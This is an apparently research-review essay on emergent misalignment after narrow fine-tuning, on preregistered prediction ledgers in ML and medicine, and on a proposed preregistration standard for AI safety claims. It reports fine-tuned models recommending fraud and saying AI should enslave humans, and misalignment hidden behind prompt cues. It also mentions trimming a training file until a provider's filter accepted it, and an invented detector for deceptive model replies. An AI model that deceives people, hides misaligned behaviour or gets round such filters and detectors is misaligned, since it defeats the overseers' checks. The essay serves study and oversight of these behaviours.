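### A result found by accident

Emergent misalignment is a change in a language model's general behaviour after training on a narrow task. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The fine-tuned model recommended fraud to make money and wrote that AI should enslave humans. Models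 trained on secure code did not change this way, nor did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for teaching.

The experiment that revealed emergent misalignment was meant to test whether a model knows that it writes insecure code, Betley recalls in *Finding emergent misalignment*. OpenAI's filter rejected the training file, so he removed suspicious examples until it passed. He then happened to ask the model how aligned it was with human values, and its low rating surprised him. A colleague suggested checking this, and they asked the model for its thoughts about humans and AIs. The published version of that question gets a misaligned answer only about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, someone who asked it ten times would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

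The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the team selected. The team also preregistered 48 questions, on which GPT-4o's rate was 5.7 per cent, close to the 5.2 per cent for a jailbroken version trained to comply with harmful requests. The Qwen model's rate was about 4 to 5 per cent on both sets. Preregistering the questions prevented the team from choosing only those that produced high rates, but the team did not preregister an expected rate.

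Rates this low are sensitive to how researchers measure them. An AI judge usually grades the answers, and Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that changing the judge and how borderline scores were treated raised the rate for the same answers from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also trained a small model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a model trained on fiction that answered serious questions in the style of a story, which the usual judge marked as misaligned. Betley replied that such errors matter more for comparing the effect's strength between models than for showing that it exists. A validity gate could require a model's misalignment rate to exceed that of a model trained on harmless data of the same kind.

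### Explanations since

In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) suggested that the training rewards malicious behaviour in code and nothing counteracts it elsewhere. If so, adding well-behaved examples should help. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in harmless data, or training on it afterwards, can leave misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues.

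Others think that the model adopts a malicious persona. This fits the finding that training on insecure code does not cause emergent misalignment when the user asks for the code for teaching, since a helpful assistant would write it for that purpose. The persona account also suggests a remedy, the inoculation prompt, which presents the bad behaviour in the training data as permitted. Such prompts do reduce emergent misalignment, but *Conditional misalignment* found that they too can leave a hidden form of it. The reduction is probably the closest this account has come to a successful prediction. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that the training lowers the model's inhibitions, so that it writes more like an ordinary person. In a test of this idea, GPT-4o judged the altered model's answers far more likely to be by a human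 than the original's, though a malicious persona could also explain that result.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most quantitative account. They measured how close the original model's activations for a test prompt were to its average activations for the harmful training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after training. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before the harmful training.

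The distance can be calculated before the harmful training, so this could become a real forecast. But Li and colleagues chose the best layer of each network after seeing the results, and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which tends to strengthen a correlation. Adding random tokens to a prompt or rewording it changed how harmful the answers were, but distance hardly predicted these changes. The team then used one set of prompts to fit a direction in the activations, which predicted the changes in another set with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. This was progress in Lakatos's sense, because the amended account could have failed on the new prompts.

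Their evidence against the persona account is weaker. When they instructed models to be evil, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08, which they take to show that emergent misalignment is something different. But the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. In Olmo, one of the four models, the correlation was about the same whether the harmful behaviour came from instructions or from training.

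### What a rating of surprise measures

Before publishing, Betley's team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real ones with plausible alternatives, and asked how surprising each would be. Researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to the team's announcement, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). The announcement does not give the number of respondents or their ratings.

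The survey is good evidence against later claims that the result was obvious. It also gives an independent estimate of the range of outcomes that informed people thought possible, which is required to calculate Meehl's index. It would be more useful if respondents gave probabilities, as Turner's commenters did.

The likelihood ratio depends on how probable each theory made the result, as well as on how much the result surprised researchers. If researchers would have put the chance of the Hitler result at 1 per cent, and a theory had implied 30 per cent, the theory's odds relative to the general view should rise about 30-fold. If every theory had implied 1 per cent, none of them would gain anything. No theory seems to have predicted emergent misalignment, so the result revealed a gap in what researchers understood without showing which explanation was right.

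A survey could help choose between explanations if supporters of each predicted different numbers. Before someone trains a model on a new harmful dataset, Li's team could register the layer, the test prompts and the weakest correlation with distance that it would accept. Supporters of the persona account could register the correlation they expect on the same prompts. If the two forecasts overlap, as the figures for Olmo suggest they might, the experiment cannot distinguish between the explanations, and the two groups should choose another measurement.

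## Predictions scored by hidden tests and public ledgers

Researchers who register a prediction usually also choose the experiment that tests it. But in a 2020 competition, entrants supplied the predictions and the organisers tested them on networks the entrants had never seen.

### A contest to predict generalisation

Two image networks may both classify every training image correctly, yet one gets 90 per cent of new images right and the other only 70. A network's generalisation gap is its accuracy on training data minus its accuracy on new data. A generalisation measure is a number calculated from the network and its training data, and it should be larger when the gap is larger. Many come from theorems that put an upper limit on the gap, based for example on the size of the weights. For practical networks these limits are usually far too loose to be informative, but theorists hoped they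 would at least rank networks correctly by the size of their gaps.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Yiding Jiang et al., 2020) tested more than 40 generalization measures on over 10,000 networks trained with different widths, depths, learning rates and other settings. Many measures based on the size of the weights ranked the networks in the wrong order. Some measures of sharpness did best. But once these results were public, anyone could design a new measure to fit them.

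Several of the same researchers then organised a competition at the NeurIPS conference of 2020. Entrants submitted code, and the organisers ran it on hidden networks, including some trained on datasets that the practice material did not contain. For each set of networks the score was

score = 100 × min over S of I(M; G | S) / H(G | S)

For a pair of networks, G is which one has the larger gap, M is which one has the larger measure, and S is any choice of up to two training settings. H is the uncertainty about G once S is known, and I is how much of that uncertainty M removes. Taking the minimum over S prevents a measure from scoring well just because it reflects, say, the network's depth. If both orders are equally likely, a measure that ranks 60 per cent of pairs correctly scores about 3. (One that ranked every pair the wrong way round would score 100, since the rule rewards information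 and ignores direction.)

The winners, Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma, scored about 23, equivalent to ranking 77 or 78 per cent of pairs correctly. Their measure combined how cleanly a network's internal representations separated the classes with its accuracy on blends of training images. The runners-up measured how robust a network was to altered copies of its training images, and the third team compared the labels of images that the network represented similarly. None of the three measures was derived from a proven limit on the gap.

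Later results also mostly went against the theory. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested whether measures worked under every change of settings, not just on average, and none did. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney (2021) found that some measures ranked the contest's networks well overall but poorly among networks of the same depth. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found that in newer networks sharpness mostly reflects settings such as the learning rate and is a poor guide to generalisation. Yi Zhang and colleagues did better than the winning entries by training an image generator on the same training data and testing each network on the generated images. Their method is useful but doesn't explain why some networks generalise better.

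### A rule that a model learned and lost

A contest like this suits measures that anyone can calculate for any network, but most theories make predictions about a particular experiment, which their authors have to run themselves. In 2026 several papers included a ledger, a list of every registered prediction and its outcome.

One of the most detailed examples is *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026). Li and Sreedhar trained a language model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it followed "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he", the more common pronoun overall. By step 925 of 4,400, it was right 94 per cent of the time on held-out names and sentences of this kind. From about step 3,500 it was almost always wrong, although it still completed "Tom cried because" correctly and the training text had not changed. The loss curve did not show this change. A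 model trained on TinyStories, where girls' names and "she" often occur together, kept the rule. Li and Sreedhar's explanation is that a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough relative to a competing pattern.

They registered 42 predictions by saving them under version control before looking at the relevant data. For seven groups of predictions, they also stated what result would falsify them.

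| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable | Did the falsifier occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on the amount of data | 0 | 1 | 0 | None named |
| Main grid of runs | 4 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Other developers' public models | 2 | 2 | 0 | None named |
| Critical frequency | 0 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Mechanism of the loss | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Restoring the rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Removing the rule | 3 | 0 | 2 | No |
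| Timing of the restoration | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| A second rule, "a" or "an" | 3 | 2 | 0 | None named |
| New test sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 | 2 of 7 |

The main grid had 18 runs, with two bodies of text, three amounts of unique data and three random seeds. Li and Sreedhar correctly predicted that the "she" rule would survive in every TinyStories run and disappear on the full web text. They were also right that four better-supported rules would survive on web text and that the similar rule for "herself" would not. They also predicted how the amount of unique web text would affect the outcome. But TinyStories differs from web text in many ways, so these successes don't show that the frequency of support explains the different outcomes.

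The theory of a critical frequency was meant to predict where the boundary between survival and loss lies, but its two registered predictions were only rankings. Rules with a higher ratio of supporting to competing examples should end with higher accuracy, and the two gender rules should have the lowest ratios. The rank correlation was 0.8 in one set of web runs and −0.5 in each of the other two, and two rules that survived had lower ratios than the gender rules. Each correlation covered only three or four rules, so the results are weak evidence for or against the theory. With four rules, a correlation of at least 0.8 occurs by chance one time in six.

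Li and Sreedhar then found that their counting program had missed most of the evidence because it recognised only single-token names. Under a simpler count, the two lost rules have ratios of 0.46 and 0.50, the only ones below 1. This is a postdiction, and they have registered a test of it on three more seeds, which they have trained but not yet examined.

### The failure in the title

The paper's subtitle refers to "asymmetric control", which means that editing the training text can destroy the rule but not restore it. Half of this was a successful prediction. When Li and Sreedhar changed every "she" that supported the rule in TinyStories to "he", the rule died in all three seeds, and partial edits did less damage. The other half was a failure. They had predicted that adding supporting sentences to the web text would bring the rule back, but it didn't, even at three times the density found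 in TinyStories. This was one of the two falsifiers that occurred. (The other concerned an internal measurement that was supposed to indicate the rule's fate in every run, and one borderline run broke the pattern.)

One possible explanation for the failure was that a third of the added sentences came after the rule had already collapsed. Li and Sreedhar registered a new test in which all of them came before the collapse, and predicted that this would work. It also failed. Without the ledger, a reader could easily think Li and Sreedhar had expected the asymmetry all along.

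### Validity gates and the unscoreable verdict

Eight of the 42 predictions received no verdict because the measurement failed a validity gate. Six of these involved an instrument gate. Li and Sreedhar tracked the rule inside the model by measuring how much more probable the model made "she" than "he" after a girl's name. A run counted only if "she" became at least 1.65 times as probable as "he" at some point, because they could not observe a rule disappearing if it had never formed. They gave no verdict when fewer than two seeds were valid.

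The other two involved an intervention gate, which required an edit to the training text to leave four unrelated rules intact. Otherwise, the edit's effect might just reflect general damage. One of the partial edits failed this check in two of three seeds. Its results would have agreed with the predictions, so applying the gate meant two fewer successes.

Gates can also make a theory look more accurate than it is if they mostly exclude predictions that would have failed. Li and Sreedhar passed 65 per cent of the predictions they could score. If they had scored the other eight as well, the figure could have been between 52 and 71 per cent, so a hit rate is incomplete without the number of unscoreable predictions.

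### A reversal and a missed transition

Two other papers had a main prediction that failed. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, studied the geometry of activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Two directions carried around a small loop in a curved space come back slightly rotated, and this rotation is called holonomy. Richards predicted that planes defined by the directions of two active SAE features would have at least 25 per cent more holonomy per unit of area than planes defined by one active and one inactive feature. Across 390 starting points, they had 26 per cent less, with an uncertainty interval from 14 to 36 per cent less.

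Richards had fixed four possible verdicts. A prediction was corroborated if the whole interval lay above the 25 per cent threshold, falsified if it lay below, inconclusive if it straddled the threshold, and undefined if the data did not allow a fair comparison. An effect in the right direction would still have failed if it was too small. A second prediction, about the size of the activations, was also falsified. A third, which ranked three types of plane, was undefined because planes with random directions overlapped too little in size with the others. Afterwards Richards found that distortion in the measuring procedure accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the main difference. This distortion might therefore explain the reversal, and no gate had covered it.

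*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) predicts when a group of language models can no longer reach a wrong consensus. In each run, 32 copies of a model discussed whether a claim was true. A copy that had already accepted r messages accepted another with probability e^(−αr), so a larger α meant each copy read fewer messages. Fukushima used 31,824 separate queries to measure how a single copy responds to messages, and calculated from this that a wrong consensus should become impossible once α exceeds 0.435 ± 0.03, the point at which each copy reads about 6.4 of the 31 others.

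The registered test was whether, above that value, groups that started mostly wrong would end in a wrong consensus less than 20 per cent of the time. In 1,414 runs the rate fell, as predicted, from 98 per cent at α = 0.20 to 75 per cent at α = 1.00, but it never came near 20 per cent.

Fukushima traced the failure to the model's leaning before it reads any messages, which depends on how a claim is worded. The average leaning in the first set of claims corresponds to a 72 per cent chance of choosing the correct answer, compared with only 54 to 63 per cent for the four claims in the experiment. The same equations reproduced the outcomes when given each claim's own leaning. The registered test was also flawed because the value 0.435 applies to discussions of unlimited length, and these lasted eight rounds. When Fukushima simulated eight rounds using the original assumptions, the rate fell below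 20 per cent only at α = 0.63, so the prediction would have failed even if every assumption about the model had been right.

On a second model, the corrected method correctly classified 15 of 16 conditions. Where a group could end up either right or wrong, it predicted the tipping point, the share of copies that must start out correct, with an average error of 0.04. These predictions used no data from group discussions. But Fukushima had registered only the rule for choosing the claims, and recalculated the predictions afterwards with an improved procedure, so they are weaker evidence than registered numbers would have been.

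### Directions and sizes

The longest ledger has 130 entries. *LawKAN* (Mishchenko and Gavrilin, 2026) builds the known rule for combining rotations into a network, so the network only has to learn what the rule leaves out. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) studies model merging, which adds the weight changes from two separately fine-tuned models to one base model. It lists 14 original predictions, each with the confidence assigned beforehand, and counts 81 including later experiments. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines when separately trained models represent the same inputs in similar ways.

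| Study | Registered predictions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Sreedhar | 42 | 22 passed, 12 failed, 8 unscoreable |
| Mishchenko and Gavrilin | 130 | 83 met, 29 refuted, 14 right in direction only, 4 without a verdict |
| Zhu | 14 | 7 held, 4 failed, 3 split |
| Richards | 3 | 2 falsified, 1 undefined |
| Fukushima | The transition point | Rejected |
| Shi and colleagues | Tests of two theorems | Main predictions held in simplified models, several failed in trained networks |

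A prediction of an effect's size usually includes its direction, so it can't succeed more often than a prediction of the direction alone. The ledgers give some idea of how much less often it succeeds. Of the LawKAN predictions that received a verdict, 66 per cent met their full threshold and 77 per cent were at least right in direction. Of the 14 predictions in Zhu's list, half held completely and 71 per cent held at least qualitatively, including those marked "split", for which the qualitative claim held but the numerical range did not. By a rough count, four of Li and Sreedhar's scored predictions required a particular size, position or time, and one of those passed, compared with 21 of the other 30.

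Predictions of direction pass more often, but by less than one might expect. Richards's main effect went the wrong way, and so did one of Zhu's, although Zhu had given the predicted direction a 60 per cent chance. Since guessing gets about half of all directions right, a correct prediction of direction at most doubles the odds that a theory is true.

A prediction of direction can be stronger evidence when rival theories predict opposite directions. Fukushima registered three explanations for why the groups in the first model went wrong: they were drawn to false content, to the model's stored beliefs, or to whatever the claim asserted. Fukushima then reworded four false claims as true denials. Under the first two explanations, the groups' conclusions about the facts should have stayed the same, while under the third they should have reversed. The conclusions reversed in all four cases.

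Precise predictions passed when they followed from mathematics. Mishchenko and Gavrilin reasoned that if a network lacks a term it needs, its error should grow in proportion to the effect it can't represent. They predicted that quadrupling the effect would multiply the error by 4.0 ± 0.5, and the measured factor was 4.10. In the same experiment, they predicted that a network that included the term would keep its error below 0.3° throughout, but the error reached 0.50°. The 0.3° limit depended on how well training would go, which their argument didn't cover. Similarly, the predictions of Shi and colleagues held where the assumptions of the theorems did and often failed elsewhere.

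A prediction of size can also fail because of measurement error. Zhu predicted that one pair of merged tasks would generate between 1.3 and 2.0 times as much interference inside the network as another pair. The measured ratio was 1.02 to 1.15, so the prediction failed. An audit then found that 75 to 90 per cent of the measured interference was rounding error from 16-bit arithmetic. With 32-bit arithmetic the ratio was 1.81 to 1.90, inside the predicted range, but Zhu kept the original verdict of failure.

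### What a hit rate leaves out

These figures don't measure the success rate of deep learning theory. The researchers chose to register their predictions and publish the failures, and they also chose the experiments, which entrants to the 2020 contest could not do. Researchers who registered predictions and then abandoned the project would not appear in the table.

Outsiders also have to trust most of the dates. Fukushima says the registrations are local files with timestamps and hashes, not entries in a third-party registry. Mishchenko and Gavrilin released a log of their predictions but keep the underlying dated journal private, offering it to editors and reviewers on request. Even a reliable date would not rule out that researchers ran the experiment before registering their prediction. Doing so can be quick, since one of Li and Sreedhar's training runs takes about half an hour on a single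 processor.

Predictions within a paper often succeed or fail together. Li and Sreedhar's three predictions about new test sentences concern models they had already tested with other sentences. If 15 of 20 independent predictions pass, the standard error of the 75 per cent hit rate is about 10 percentage points. If the 20 predictions instead form four groups that each pass or fail as a whole, the standard error is about 22 points.

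Easy predictions also raise the score. For example, Zhu predicted that all the numerical checks would pass, and Li and Sreedhar predicted that a hundredth of the normal dose of supporting sentences would not restore the rule. Both are sensible checks on an experiment, but passing them does little to support a theory. Mishchenko and Gavrilin also count some entries as met because a second outcome they had named in advance occurred, which widens the tolerance.

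Stating probabilities for predictions lets readers see which ones the author expected to pass. Zhu gave numerical confidences for ten of the 14 predictions, with an average of 60 per cent. Five of those ten held, four failed and one was split, so the average was about right. But the individual confidences hardly separated the successes from the failures. Excluding the split prediction, their mean squared error was 0.242, compared with 0.25 for giving every prediction a 50 per cent chance.

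## How preregistration has worked, and a standard for safety claims

The ledgers published in 2026 were all voluntary. Medicine and psychology have used preregistration for longer, and medicine has sometimes required it. Their experience gives a better idea of what preregistration changes and what a standard for safety claims would need.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. The primary outcome is the one the researchers will use to judge the treatment. If they don't have to name it in advance, they can pick whichever measure improved.

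*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and all 25 later ones were. The treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57 per cent) but in only 2 of the later ones (8 per cent).

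Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so nearly half could have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards. This is the most useful part of the evidence because it compares measures within the same trials. It shows that registration removed the opportunity to choose a favorable outcome after seeing the results, but it doesn't show how often earlier researchers had done so.

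The comparison between periods is weaker, because registration began for all the trials at about the same time as other changes. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some of these changes as explanations. About the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo (60 per cent before and 64 per cent after), and companies helped to fund nearly all the later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. But regulators approved fewer new heart drugs from about 1998, so the later treatments may have been less effective.

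The choice of primary outcome also changed, but this doesn't explain the decline. By a rough sorting of the trials that Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the earlier ones and 4 of the later ones used an intermediate measure, such as blood pressure or artery width, which is often easier to improve than survival. Among trials judged by deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

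### Psychology papers

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96 per cent reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of the registered reports.

In a registered report, the journal's promise to publish could matter as much as the authors' commitment to an analysis. To separate the two, *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) left out registered reports and matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 non-preregistered studies on similar topics from the same years. The table adds two earlier comparisons that the paper cites, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues.

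| Comparison | Type of preregistration | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both types | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both types | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistration only | 69% | 68% |

Van den Akker's team predicted in their own preregistration that preregistered studies would have fewer positive results, but the data did not support this. This suggests that much of the gap in Scheel's comparison came from journals agreeing to publish negative results. However, Van den Akker's team counted only the registered hypotheses in preregistered studies and almost every reported test in the others, which could have hidden a difference. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 compared with 116.

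None of these comparisons firmly establishes that preregistration caused the difference. Researchers who preregister may be more careful, and they may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. The same problem affects the oldest example, a parapsychology journal that began reviewing studies before data collection in the 1970s. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) call their evidence from this journal circumstantial. A causal test would need random assignment, or a rule that applied to some journals and not to similar ones. A machine learning conference could run such a test by asking a random half of willing authors to preregister.

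Researchers also depart from their plans without telling readers. Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Two followed their plans exactly, one disclosed every deviation, and nine disclosed none. Deviating can be reasonable if readers know about it. Van den Akker's team, for example, changed one analysis after registering it, explained why, and reported the results of both the original and changed analyses.

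### A paper on rigour that the journal retracted

A November 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* appeared to provide strong evidence for preregistration. John Protzko and colleagues had studied 16 new findings using preregistration, large samples and open methods. They reported a replication rate of 86 per cent, compared with 30 to 70 per cent in some other analyses, according to the news story *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. (A later project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, replicated 55 per cent of 274 published claims.) One of Protzko's co-authors was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration.

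Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then compared the paper with the team's records. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they reported that the team had originally planned to test whether effects shrink merely because scientists study them, not to study replicability. The team had not preregistered its analyses of replicability, although it said in the paper that it had.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months also found that the team had selected outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, describes it in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). She looked for the preregistrations of the pilot studies that the paper mentioned and found only a handful. Referees had asked about the pilots before publication.

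The retraction removes one piece of evidence for these practices, but it doesn't show that they fail. Critics could expose the problem because the records were public, but they compared the records with the paper only after it was published, when the Center for Open Science had already promoted it under the heading *the reforms are working*. Someone needs to be responsible for comparing the record with the report before anyone relies on the result.

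### The NeurIPS workshops

Machine learning researchers tried the registered report at a computer vision workshop in 2019. The call for papers, *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?*, gave authors 11 weeks for their experiments. Larger trials followed at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *The pre-registration experiment*, complained that conferences reward papers for beating the best score on a benchmark, so negative results go unpublished and other groups waste time repeating the experiments.

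The 2021 workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, describes a two-stage process. Authors first submitted a proposal of up to five pages with no results from the planned experiments, and referees judged whether the experiments could prove or disprove the hypotheses. If a proposal was accepted, its authors presented it at the workshop in December and had until the following May to submit the results. A second review checked only whether they had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the proposal.

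The 2020 workshop produced a volume of 23 papers with results, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2021). Authors later reported results for seven of the eight proposals presented as talks, but not for the eighth, on competing agents. The 2021 workshop accepted ten proposals, and its volume appeared in 2022.

At least four of the 23 papers reported clear failures. One team had expected three features of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, to make networks harder to fool with tiny changes to their inputs, but none produced a significant improvement. Another tried to play two Atari games with a partly quantum network, without meaningful success. The organisers wanted to see results like these published. Judging by their abstracts, though, most of the papers tested whether a method would help, not whether a theory had predicted the right number.

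NeurIPS does not seem to have hosted the workshop again. Its 2026 conference instead has a reproducibility track for papers that a journal has already accepted. At the European Conference on Computer Vision that year, *E.T.* (2026), a workshop on scientific theories of how networks learn to represent data, asked for preregistered papers.

### A template for predictive models

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a lighter form of preregistration that needs no referees. It is meant to stop researchers from choosing a version of the problem that makes their model look good. In earlier work on social media sharing, a model could predict with almost 100 per cent accuracy whether a post would get at least ten shares. On the same data, a model of the number of shares explained only about 35 per cent of the variation. Few posts reach ten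 shares, so a model can score well on the first task by nearly always predicting that a post won't.

Researchers fill in the template twice. Before training, they record the question, the outcome, the inputs, how they will divide and clean the data, how they will measure success, and which simpler methods they will compare their model with. After choosing a model but before testing it, they record the method, its settings, any changes to the plan, and whether they have already seen the test data.

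Hofman's team watched six doctoral students use the template in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers, with 12 possible outcomes to choose from. Several needed reminders to commit to one plan instead of listing options. Afterwards the team asked the students what they would do if the test accuracy were disappointing. Three described steps that involved going back to the test data, though they had just learned why the template doesn't allow it. This would make the final score too optimistic if they didn't report it. Five of the six still saw benefits in the template. With only six students and no comparison group, the study shows that the problem is real but not how much the template reduces it.

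The template can make a reported accuracy more trustworthy, but it has no field for the result the researchers expect or for a result that would prove them wrong. To test a theory, researchers would have to add both fields.

### The case for AI governance

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue that governments need preregistration because they base policy on AI research that is growing too fast to check. By their figures, the number of papers in information and computer science rose by 72 per cent between 2019 and 2024. They want publishers to require preregistration, larger samples and the reporting of negative results, and they suggest that publicly funded computing centres could pay for the extra experiments.

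Their main evidence comes from other fields. A 2010 economics paper linked high public debt to slow growth, and governments cited it in support of spending cuts before other economists found errors in its calculations. In cancer biology, a project set out to repeat 193 experiments but could complete only 50, and the effects it found were on average 85 per cent smaller than the originals. These cases show the harm unreliable research can do, but preregistration would not have prevented all of it. The economists found the errors by checking the data and calculations, so a standard for safety claims also has to give someone access to the data and calculations behind them.

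### Eight things to record

The standard proposed here would apply only to predictions that a developer or regulator uses to argue that a model is safe. It has eight items.

The preregistration record starts by describing the predicted quantity exactly enough that someone else could measure it, including the model, the test data, the scoring rule and the number of runs. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) explains that ordinary preregistration forms have researchers state how much data they will collect so that they can't keep collecting until they like the result. In deep learning, researchers could similarly keep adding random seeds until they like the result.

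Researchers next state a point forecast, its tolerance, and the probability that the result will fall within that tolerance. The tolerance needs both an upper and a lower bound, even if only one matters for safety, whereas Marin gave only a lower bound for its largest model.

The rival forecast is what a simple method predicts, such as no change from the last model. OpenAI's simulation of deployment for GPT-5.4 did not beat the no-change forecast overall. If the tolerance includes the rival forecast's value, a success may still show that the preregistered forecast is dependable, but it gives little reason to believe the theory.

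Validity gates need a stricter rule for safety claims than for research. When a measurement fails a gate, a researcher can record "no verdict" and move on. A developer who wants to release a model should treat the failure as a lack of support for the safety claim, because the developer still doesn't know whether the claim is true.

The record also names the falsifier and what the developer will do if it occurs, such as delaying the release, adding another safeguard or no longer using the theory in safety arguments. A developer that decides this only after the prediction fails will have a strong financial reason to treat the failure as unimportant.

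Finally, the record names a record-keeper outside the company and sets a reporting deadline. The record-keeper compares the final report with the registration, which nobody did in time for Protzko's paper. If no report arrives by the deadline, the registry marks the prediction as unreported, so a developer can't hide a failure by not reporting it.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer has a detector that reads a language model's activations and flags deceptive replies, in which the model asserts something it represents internally as false. The developer thinks that larger models represent the difference between deceptive and honest replies more distinctly. On three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, the detector missed 24, 17 and then 12 per cent of deceptive replies. If the trend continues, it will miss 8.5 per cent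 on the next model.

| Item | Entry in the invented registration |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of 2,000 deceptive replies that the detector flags, at a setting that flags 1% of honest replies |
| Point and tolerance | 91.5%, with a 90% chance of a result between 89.5% and 93.5% |
| Rival forecast | 88%, the same as for the last model |
| Validity gates | Two outside judges agree on at least 95% of the labels. The model answers the same questions correctly when it has no reason to deceive. A rule that sees only the length of a reply flags under 5% of the deceptive ones. The model mentions being tested in under 2% of replies. |
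| Falsifier | Any result outside the tolerance when every gate has passed |
| Consequence of failure | Below 89.5%, or if a gate fails, the developer can't use the detector to justify release. Above 93.5%, it can use the measured rate but not the trend. |
| Record-keeper | An outside institute that writes the test, keeps it secret and logs every forecast about the detector |
| Deadline | 30 days after training ends, or the release date if that comes first |

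The number of replies matters as much as the tolerance. If the detector really catches 88 per cent, as the rival forecast predicts, it has about a 2 per cent chance of landing inside the tolerance by luck. With only 200 replies, that chance would be 25 per cent, and a detector that really catches 91.5 per cent would fail about three times in ten. (These figures assume that the replies are independent. If many came from the same few scenarios, the institute would need more of them.)

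A forecast is useful even though the developer can measure the detector on the new model, because that test covers only deception that the institute has set up. The developer also wants to rely on the detector when the model deceives someone unprompted, and nobody can measure the detection rate there because nobody has a list of the cases. A theory that has repeatedly predicted the rate on new kinds of deception deserves more trust in that situation than one fitted to each result afterwards. A single success on this trend would justify only a little of that trust.

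### Objections

Preregistration takes time that researchers could spend exploring. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said that it made projects longer and more stressful but still recommended it. It doesn't seem to make research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports as more rigorous and about equally novel and creative. The standard also doesn't require preregistration for exploratory work, such as the research in which Betley's team found emergent misalignment by accident. A developer would need to preregister only when it used an explanation of emergent misalignment to argue that its next model was safe.

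Some psychologists think preregistration distracts from the real problem. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that weak theories matter more, and that registering a prediction does nothing to strengthen the theory behind it. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, adds that a field could replicate all its findings and still not accumulate knowledge. They are right that filling in a form doesn't produce a theory, and a developer could complete all eight items using a fitted curve. But a theorist who has to give a number and a tolerance soon finds out whether her theory implies one. Commenting on Hullman's account of the retraction, the statistician Andrew Gelman says preregistration makes it harder to get impressive results from bad science, which gives researchers less reason to do bad science, though it doesn't turn bad science into good science.

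A company may train its largest model only once, so nobody can repeat the test, and one success is weak evidence. If a forecaster's 90 per cent ranges contain the result only 60 per cent of the time, she still has a 22 per cent chance of being right three times in a row. The chance of ten in a row is below 1 per cent, but a single company might need many years to train ten such models. Developers could build a record faster by pooling their forecasts, and by registering predictions for medium-sized models left out of the fit, as Marin did with Delphi. Several predictions about the same run help less, because one fault in the run can make them all wrong.

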